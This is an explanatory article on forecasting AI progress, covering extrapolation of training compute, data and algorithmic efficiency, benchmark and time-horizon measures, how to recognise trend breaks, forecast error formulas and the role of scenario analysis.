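# Trend extrapolation and scenario analysis in AI forecasting when trends break

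## What is being forecast, and what counts as a break

Methods for forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI) include trend extrapolation, scenario analysis, expert surveys and prediction markets. Trend extrapolation means fitting a growth curve to past figures for a quantity that has grown steadily, such as the amount of computing that goes into the largest models, and continuing the curve. Scenario analysis means writing several internally consistent accounts of the future and asking what a government or company would need to do in each. Extrapolation yields a number and a date, and both are only as good as the assumption that growth will continue at its old rate. Much of the disagreement over the two methods is about how often that assumption fails and how soon anyone can tell.

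### Inputs and outputs

Most AI forecasts use inputs, which developers buy or invent, to predict outputs, meaning what the finished models can do. The central input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Outsiders estimate it from the size of the model and its dataset, or from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, according to *AI in 2030*, a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases on AI. Another input is data, the text and other material that a model learns from, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The training sets of language models have grown by a factor of 2.7 a year.

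Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Researchers measure it by comparing older and newer models that perform equally well. If the newer model took a third as much compute to train, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a base year. A developer that uses ten times as much training compute as in the base year, with methods three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute.

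These inputs depend on one another. Epoch AI argues that compute determines the pace of AI progress, partly because the most useful new algorithms have been those that let developers use more compute. It also calls this a key uncertainty, because capabilities could improve faster than it projects if compute is not the bottleneck.

Outputs are harder to measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Scores can't exceed 100%, and models can reach the ceiling quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American policy institute RAND, describes how this happened with MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Accuracy rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024, close to the 90% or so that human experts reach. After that,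 the test could hardly distinguish between the best models. A forecaster who saw the curve flatten would have learned very little about the models, because the flattening reflected the limits of the test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round the ceiling by combining 41 benchmarks, easy and hard, into one number per model. Epoch AI works out their relative difficulty from the models that have taken more than one of them. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI fits all of these at once to the formula

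expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope sets how fast the score rises from there. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a rise in capability from 140 to 150 points raises the expected score from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark of the same difficulty but with a slope of 0.08, the same rise raises it only from 39% to 59%. Epoch AI anchors the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) at 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses the method to estimate algorithmic progress and to look for sudden accelerations.

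The time horizon is more tangible. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the task length where the curve crosses 50%.

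A time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it did not have an even chance on every task of about that length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

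### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth is proportional to its current size. On an ordinary chart, it looks flat for years and then shoots up, and a reader can see a turning point almost anywhere. On a logarithmic scale, equal multiples are the same distance apart, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, which bends only if the growth rate changes.

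Forecasters state the steepness of the line either as a yearly growth factor, g, or as a doubling time in months, d. Each gives the other:

d = 12 × ln 2 / ln g, and g = 2^(12/d).

Growth of 4.5 times a year means a doubling about every 5.5 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 4.5). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, or growth of 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the revised figures of January 2026, puts the newer pace at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

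Small differences in the growth rate compound. Compute grows 1,024-fold in five years if it multiplies by four each year, and 3,125-fold if it multiplies by five. Extrapolating the usual estimate of past growth, "four to five times" a year, therefore gives a threefold range for the level of compute five years out, even if the trend does not break.

ECI scores can be plotted without taking a logarithm. Under the index's formula, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor (ten points multiply them by about 8 on ARC-AGI and 2.2 on WeirdML), so odds that grow by a constant factor each year appear as a straight line. But the spacing of the points depends on the formula, and a different formula could stretch the scale enough to straighten a bend in the trend or create one.

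### What counts as a break

A structural break is a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series that the fitted model did not allow for. Whether something is a break therefore depends partly on which curve was fitted. A forecaster who had fitted accelerating growth would not call an acceleration a break. METR compared straight-line, hyperbolic and exponential curves on time horizons up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. It set aside the logistic curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off, because the data show no sign of levelling. But the first half of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so a good exponential fit is weak evidence against a later plateau. When only that half has been observed, small differences in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling.

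Take an invented quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, so that it stands at 16 in year 4. The trend points to 32 for year 5, and the figure comes in at 64. Any of four histories could lie behind it:

| | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend, for comparison | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Noise | 64 | 60 | 135 | 250 |
| Temporary deviation | 64 | 128 | 128 | 256 |
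| Level shift | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| Slope change | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |

With noise, the quantity stayed on trend and the year 5 measurement was wrong. In a temporary deviation, the quantity really did rise above the trend, perhaps because one developer made a large purchase early, and the trend later caught up. In a level shift, the quantity jumps and then grows at its old rate, so it stays at twice its old trend permanently. In a slope change, the growth rate itself changes, here from doubling to quadrupling.

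In year 5 no statistical method can distinguish the four cases, because their data are identical. The temporary deviation and the level shift do not differ until year 7. Yet for year 10 the old trend gives 1,024, the level shift 2,048 and the slope change 65,536. Missing the level shift leaves a forecast wrong by a constant factor of two, but the error from missing the slope change doubles every year.

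Real measurements blur this further. METR puts the error bars on a time horizon at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. Two estimates have to lie more than a factor of four apart before such bars stop overlapping, and in the invented series the slope change does not get that far from the level shift until year 8, three years after it began. (Comparisons between models are a bit tighter than this, and a line through many models does better than a pair of points.)

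A change in measurement can also bend a trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and updated 53 of the old ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the correction of a statistical mistake. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, which flattens the newest end of the trend line even though the models themselves did not change. At a seven-month doubling time, a 20% reduction is equivalent to a little over two months of progress.

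Some cases fall between the types. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the fast growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. If that happens, the horizon will return to its old growth rate but stay above its old trend line. Over a long enough window this is a level shift, but during the fast years it looks like a slope change. The transition may also be gradual. Epoch AI's web article on the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that the paper models an acceleration with a single breakpoint, while real ones might be more continuous.

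### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about the future with a probability, such as a 70% chance that someone will have trained a model with 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028. Anyone with the figures can check it after that date, and over many such claims they can see whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A conditional forecast is a claim about what will happen if a stated assumption holds. For example, the same forecaster might say the chance drops to 30% if the supply of advanced chips halves in 2027. Nobody can score that claim unless the supply does halve.

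A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, usually one of a set and often given without a probability. For example, chips might become scarce in 2027, developers turn to algorithms that need less compute, smaller firms catch up, and regulators miss this because they watched only the largest training runs. Readers can check whether the account is coherent and whether current plans would still work if it happened, but without a probability they have little basis for scoring it as a forecast.

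Extrapolations shift between conditional and unconditional claims. Epoch AI opens its study by asking what will happen if current trends persist to 2030, and later claims that the most likely outcome is that they mostly will. A reader can accept the answer to the conditional question and still doubt that the trends will persist.

### Which should be the default

Epoch AI holds that a forecaster should look at how a quantity has grown, investigate the causes, and assume that the growth will continue "unless there is some obvious reason to prevent this". Its best evidence is training compute, which has grown at roughly the same pace for more than fourteen years. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend in 2020 could have predicted the size of 2024's largest training run with reasonable accuracy. There is also a mechanism behind the growth, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more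 compute.

The rule still requires the forecaster to look for reasons the trend might break. Epoch AI examined investment, data, power and chip supply and found no clear obstacle to the trend before 2030. It thinks the most credible sources of a departure are investors or regulators, a shortage of chips or energy, or a change in how developers make AI, such as substantial automation of research. A sceptic can name a possible obstacle in any year, but that doesn't show when it will take effect. Someone who had lowered their compute forecast for every plausible obstacle since 2010 would have repeatedly forecast too little.

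Epoch AI acknowledges that the method needs a benchmark on which models already make progress, and that it cannot predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human, will arrive. Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose growth is at issue, commissioned the study, though the conclusions are the authors' own.

Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". Extrapolation assumes that trends continue, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, which are the events governments most need warning about. The dates people ask for are also especially unreliable. The median date AI researchers gave for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. Researchers who were asked in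 2023 about the full automation of labour instead gave a median of 2116.

Even a well-calibrated probability may be of little use to policymakers. A minister who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given policy would change that chance, so Sarma and colleagues ask for forecasts conditional on different investment or diplomatic choices. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without waiting for agreement on its odds. Forecasts can also change what they describe. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a target that chipmakers planned to hit. A trend that depends on shared expectations can last for decades, but it can also end when people stop expecting it to continue.

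The two positions are closer on inputs than they sound. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends as a highly robust signal and specific timeline predictions as a weak one, and their subject is the arrival of AGI, which Epoch AI does not try to date either. They disagree about whether a planner should start with the trend line and adjust it, or start with a range of futures that includes the trend continuing. One difficulty with the second approach is that no budget covers every plausible future, so planners have to choose among them using probabilities that usually go unstated. The RAND paper addresses part of this problem when it warns that appeals to catastrophic risk can justify almost any precautionary spending.

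Their report synthesizes published work and offers no new evidence on how often trends break. Language models largely drafted it under the authors' direction. Sarma and colleagues say that their analysis also relies on a trend, since it largely assumes that investment and scaling will continue, if at varying rates. They consider a new "AI winter", a long stagnation in the field, plausible but do not develop that scenario.

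## Extrapolating training compute and data

Training compute has one of the longest steady trends in AI, so many forecasts start from it. The forecaster chooses which models to count, estimates the compute used to train each, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the estimates and extends the line. The forecaster must then ask whether anyone could build, power and pay for the hardware the line implies.

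### From models to a growth rate

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which uses data up to May 2024, defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. The training compute of frontier models grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010. For the wider set of notable models, which qualify through citations, record results, historical importance or heavy use, it grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. Training compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from mid-2017, but they started small. After they caught up with the largest systems around 2020, the training compute of the ten largest language models grew about fivefold a year.

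Including just two models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, lowers the estimated growth in training compute since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year, because they used so much compute on simulated games of Go. Epoch AI excludes them as atypical. Its recommended figure of four to five times a year is a judgement based on several fits, not the confidence interval of any one of them.

Where a developer publishes nothing, outsiders can estimate compute from the hardware:

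training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × length of run,

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. *My picture of the present in AI*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes such an estimate for Claude Mythos, a 2026 model from Anthropic. It assumes the equivalent of 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for three months. The product is about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If the true number of chips and the true length of the run were both half as large, the answer would be four times too high.

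Errors of that size hardly affect a trend that spans 14 years and a billionfold increase, but they matter a great deal over short periods. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, the 90% interval for yearly growth was 1.5x to 11.8x.

The forecaster fits the line log10(compute) = a + b × year to the data, which gives a yearly growth factor of 10^b. If the slope b is 0.65, compute grows about 4.5-fold a year. To get an interval, Epoch AI resamples its set of models at random many times and refits the line each time.

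### Continuing the line

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) extrapolates the trend to a largest training run of about 10^29 FLOP by 2030, a thousand times the compute of the leading models when it was published. To rise a thousandfold in the 4.6 years to spring 2030, compute must grow about 4.5-fold a year. The two slower rates in this table become relevant if training runs stop getting longer.

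| Growth factor per year | Rise over 4.6 years | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 68-fold | 7.5 years |
| 3 | 157-fold | 6.3 years |
| 4 | about 590-fold | 5.0 years |
| 5 | about 1,640-fold | 4.3 years |

Assuming fourfold rather than fivefold annual growth greatly changes the projected level of training compute, but it delays the thousandfold rise by only about eight months. The uncertainty is therefore less of a problem for predicting when runs will pass a regulatory threshold than for supplying the chips for the runs of 2030.

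Epoch AI checked its estimate that training compute grows 4x a year by extrapolating from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and released in May 2020. The extrapolation gives 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 × 10^25 FLOP for December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimates that training the two models took 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

This extrapolation looks more accurate than it is, because the growth rate came from data that already included both models. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Those rates put the largest training run of December 2023 between 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a fifteenfold range. Gemini Ultra falls near the bottom of that range. A forecaster in 2020 who used the frontier rate, which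 seems the natural choice, would have overestimated compute by a factor of more than five in three and a half years.

### What the growth consists of

Epoch AI splits the growth of frontier training compute since 2018 into three factors:

| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Length of training run | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
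| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

Because the three factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth divided by the sum of all three logarithms. Together they imply growth of about 3.6x a year, somewhat below the 4.2x that Epoch AI measures directly, because many models lack data on at least one factor. Better utilisation may have contributed another 1.1x a year, but only 22 models have data on it.

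The same growth can also be divided into growth in spending and growth in compute per dollar. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) attribute roughly fourfold yearly growth to a 2.5-fold rise in investment and a 1.5-fold rise in compute per dollar. On those figures, spending accounts for about 70% of the growth on a log scale. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that spending has grown at a similar rate. The cost of the most compute-intensive runs, with the price of the hardware spread over its useful life, has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. But Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rises only 1.3-fold a year, and combining those two rates gives 3.1-fold yearly growth, well short of the measured growth in compute.

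Splitting the trend up is useful mainly because each factor has its own limit. The limit on chip speed looks distant, since Epoch AI cites a theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least a fiftyfold improvement, or about 11 years of growth at 1.41 times a year. Training runs will stop getting longer much sooner, because a developer that trains for longer is stuck with its old methods and chips, while a rival that starts later can use better ones. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that the trend would reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). *AI in 2030* mentions reports that frontier runs had already settled at around two months.

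If training runs had not become longer, training compute would have grown about 2.7x a year since 2018 instead of 4.2x. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI estimate growth of 2.5x to 3x a year once runs stop lengthening, and discuss whether the slowdown has already begun. They still expect a run of 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade. That is compatible with their slower growth rate. Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and reaching 10^29 from there by the end of 2030 requires growth of only 2.6x a year.

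### When runs outgrow the supply of chips

*AI in 2030* expects the installed capacity of leading AI chips to grow by 2.3 a year, about half as fast as training runs. The runs can outpace the chips for a while because they start small: in 2025 a frontier run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while in progress. Longer runs also add compute without adding chips. If run length stays fixed, the time until a single run needs every available chip is

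years = ln(capacity available / capacity in use) / ln(growth of runs / growth of capacity).

The first ratio is 40 if all the world's chips are available, but no developer has them all. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, from May 2026, estimates the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20% to 30% at the end of 2025, so a tenth of the total is a fairly generous allowance for one of them. The table is based on the assumption that training runs grow by a factor of 4.5 a year.

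| Growth of capacity per year | Until one run fills all AI chips | Until one run fills a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 5.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 2.5 | 6.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 3.3 | 11.9 years | 4.5 years |

The growth rate of AI compute capacity is uncertain. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's estimates for all major chip designers, reports that capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. By October 2026, Epoch AI had found that the capacity added each quarter had grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too.

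If training runs stayed on the old trend from September 2025, they would use up one developer's tenth of the world's chips between late 2027 and early 2030. The practical limit comes earlier, because a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. Taking a larger share of the world's chips would postpone that limit. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing by a factor of 4 a year and OpenAI's by a factor of 3, both faster than world capacity. But a share can't exceed 100%, so eventually runs of fixed length can grow no faster than the supply of chips. A forecaster can therefore know in advance that growth will slow, even though the date depends on uncertain growth rates.

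### Power, money and data

The power demand of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 2.1 a year, more slowly than their compute, because newer chips do more work per watt and longer runs add compute without drawing more power. The largest runs of 2025 drew over 100 megawatts. Continuing the trend gives about 10 gigawatts by 2030, and only the largest power plants generate that much. Epoch AI concedes that anything beyond a few gigawatts might be unachievable by then. It expects developers to reach at least a few gigawatts by spreading runs over several sites and building their own supply from gas, or solar panels and batteries.

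The chips for a run of that size would cost about 200 billion dollars. In 2025 Epoch AI thought this plausible because AI developers' revenues had been roughly tripling each year and companies had already committed to clusters that would keep the trend going until 2028. Spending has since risen steeply. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023.

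Epoch AI finds three departures from the trend most credible. The first is that investors or regulators limit spending. In an investment downturn, Epoch AI thinks developers might cut back on large training runs and concentrate on serving existing models cheaply, which makes sense if capabilities have stalled. The second is a shortage of chips or energy, which would limit the number of chips in a run. The third is automated research, whose effect on the trend is the hardest to predict. It could speed up compute growth by attracting more investment, or make compute a less reliable indicator of progress.

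Extrapolating training data is less reliable than extrapolating compute. People have written an estimated 10^14 to 10^15 tokens of public text, and on current trends a single training run could use all of it before 2030. Images, audio and video might enlarge the stock tenfold, but training sets are growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, so this would delay exhaustion by only 2.3 years.

Epoch AI expects developers to get around this with synthetic data, which models generate themselves. Reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, turned tens of millions of tokens of human-provided data into trillions of generated tokens. Compute could therefore keep growing after the number of human-written tokens levels off, in which case a forecast that both trends would end together would be wrong. It is still unclear how far synthetic data can replace human-written data. *Model size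 scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, includes a guess that a frontier model of 2028 will have less than a quarter of the data it could use.

### How large the errors should be

A trend can hold perfectly well and a forecast from it still miss. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, work out by how much, using the costs of technologies. They treat the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecaster averages the changes over the past m years to estimate the drift and then projects it τ years ahead. The variance of the error is about

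K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from accumulating shocks, which add K² to the variance for every year ahead. The second comes from the estimate of the drift, which has a variance of K²/m. Any error in the estimated growth rate repeats every year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance τ² times. The terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, and beyond that point the uncertain growth rate contributes more. A forecaster who estimates K from the same data should also multiply the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which matters only when m is small.

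Fitting a straight line to the logarithms, as Epoch AI does, means assuming that each departure is temporary and the series always returns to the line. In a random walk, every shock is a small, permanent level shift, so the forecast starts from the latest value instead of from the line.

If we assume that K for training compute is 0.3, between the paper's values for transistors (0.24) and DRAM memory chips (0.38), then a five-year forecast based on 15 years of data has a standard deviation of 0.77 in natural logarithms. This means 95% of outcomes fall within a factor of about 4.6 either side of the forecast. That range is much wider than the threefold gap between fourfold and fivefold annual growth over the same five years, and the calculation assumes that the underlying growth rate never changes.

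Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from solar panels to beer. From each past year, they forecast as far ahead as the data allowed, using only the five latest yearly changes. This makes 8,212 possible forecasts, 6,391 of them no more than 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another.

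Adding a parameter for this persistence made the formula match the errors at almost every horizon. With this correction, Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, whereas the uncorrected formula gives about 1%. However, they chose the parameter's value, 0.63, to match the errors, and a weighted average of direct estimates from the individual technologies was only 0.25.

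The errors also shrank as the window of past data grew from 4 years to 16, as they should if growth rates are stable. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge clear structural breaks in their data but argue that these are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible.

That is good evidence for extrapolation in general, but it only partly applies to AI. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, that showed no significant improvement over the full record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and training compute grows far faster than any technology in the sample improved. The fastest, DNA sequencing, fell in cost by a factor of about 2.3 a year.

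The formula assumes a constant drift, so it fails when the slope changes. If the drift changes by δ just after the forecast, the error gains an extra δτ however much data the forecaster has. Suppose compute growth slows from a factor of 4.5 a year to a factor of 3. After five years the forecast is too high by a factor of 1.5^5, or 7.6, which lies outside the 95% range in the example above. After the break, the older data also biases new estimates of the drift. If 3 of the 15 yearly changes come from after the break, the average is still off by four-fifths of δ, while the formula treats all 15 as equally informative.

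### Measuring the trend in 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The largest training run it knew of was Grok 4, which was more than a year old. If training compute had kept growing 4x to 5x a year after Grok 4, the largest run by that month would have used roughly 2.5 to 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Either growth had slowed or someone had trained a larger model without disclosing enough to estimate its compute.

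Training the larger model was physically possible. According to Epoch AI, the Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. At the speed and utilisation assumed in the Mythos estimate, three months of training there would provide 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP. The Mythos estimate is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, 2.6 times the figure for Grok 4, but it is weak evidence that the trend held. It relies on a guess about how much of a company's capacity went into the run, so it isn't independent evidence of whether runs have kept pace with capacity.

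In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg plots the largest estimate in Epoch AI's database up to each month and warns that figures for undisclosed models are uncertain and may be revised. This running maximum can never fall, and it can level off either because developers stop building larger models or because they stop publishing details of the models they build. Counts of large models have a similar weakness. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but it counts only models whose compute it can estimate.

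What counts as training compute has also become less clear. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each new GPT model had been about 100 times larger than the last. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, the initial phase of learning from a large dataset, but it used less than GPT-4.5. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributed this to market pressure. OpenAI had not yet learned to scale up post-training, the later phase that includes reinforcement learning, and did not want to wait. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute went into the final training runs of released models. Compute for final runs can therefore fall while the total compute used to develop models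 keeps growing.

Epoch AI has responded by tracking data centres, which are harder to hide, through satellite images and permits. It finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added estimates of how much compute each of five leading developers uses. These figures set an upper limit on the size of training runs but are much less informative about their actual size, because a company that doubles its chips and uses the new ones to serve customers can look the same from outside as one that has doubled its largest training run.

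## Extrapolating algorithmic progress

Outsiders can estimate training compute by counting chips, but they have to infer algorithmic progress indirectly. Researchers measure how much models have improved, subtract the improvement that extra compute would explain, and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method with how economists estimate productivity growth, which is the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. Errors in the measured improvement, the compute estimates or the assumed relation between them all end up in the estimate of algorithmic progress, and extrapolating the trend carries them into the forecast.

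### From scores to an efficiency gain

The estimate starts from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's performance to its size and its training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that scaling cannot remove. The other letters are constants.

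To allow for better methods, they multiply N by e^(ut) and D by e^(vt), where t is the number of years since a base year. A later model can then reach the same loss with fewer parameters and less data. Training compute F is roughly 6 × N × D, so the ratio between the compute needed in the base year and the compute needed t years later is

F(0) / F(t) = e^((u + v)t).

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew by 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x), which most people round to 3x. Over two years, this compounds to 7.2x, so a loss that took 10^24 FLOP to reach in 2021 should have taken about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in 2023. Continuing the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, but they did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold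 gain anywhere in their data.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces the loss with the capability score C behind the ECI and assumes that

C = k × ln F + b,

where b stands for the quality of the methods. Setting C equal in two different years gives a compute ratio of e^(Δb/k), where Δb is the rise in b between them.

The paper estimates k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which comes in several sizes trained with the same methods. This makes it easier to separate the effect of scale from the effect of better methods, which was hard with the older approach because the newest models have usually also used the most compute. However, the estimate uses only 12 models. k averages 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, which gives algorithmic progress of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

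Small changes in k have large effects on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Using only Llama 2 (k = 0.20) gives 4x a year, and using only Llama 3.1 (k = 0.12) gives 20x. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

The 2024 estimate also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. In the Epoch AI newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led both studies, calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". His best guess, which includes post-training,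 is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. That is well above the roughly 3.5x that time-horizon data imply.

### Frontier and catch-up progress

Frontier progress is the extra capability a leading developer gets from better methods at a given level of compute. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it depends on how well the old methods would have worked with far more compute than anyone gave them.

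The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures the catch-up rate directly. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it lists the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to their compute over time. For 2023 to 2025, compute falls by 16x a year on the median line and by 57x a year on a weighted average of the lines. The post's overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

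The individual trend lines averaged in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from about 9x to 30,000x a year. The steepest starts with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with much less, but no discoveries made in that week could explain the difference.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Dropping both models lowered the weighted average only to 44x and left the median at 16x, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still thinks the method overstates progress, partly because developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them for the benchmarks. Even so, he forecast that the compute needed for one of the scores would fall roughly 13-fold over the year to September 2026, not far from the post's 20-fold.

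Catch-up can be faster because followers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Distillation helps frontier developers much less, since they have no stronger model to copy. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds a similar difference between progress at the frontier and below it. At the frontier, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while shared algorithmic progress contributed a factor of 7.5. Below the frontier, the compute needed to reach modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000-fold.

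Someone forecasting what the best models will do therefore needs the frontier rate, while a regulator setting a compute threshold needs the catch-up rate. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. At 3x a year, others can reproduce it with 10^25 FLOP after about two years, at 16x after ten months, and at 60x after less than seven months. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that the training could eventually take place on clusters too small for them to monitor.

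### Whether the gains depend on scale

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If algorithmic efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI's essay offers two explanations. Developers have greatly improved their training data, and a few innovations may save more compute in larger models.

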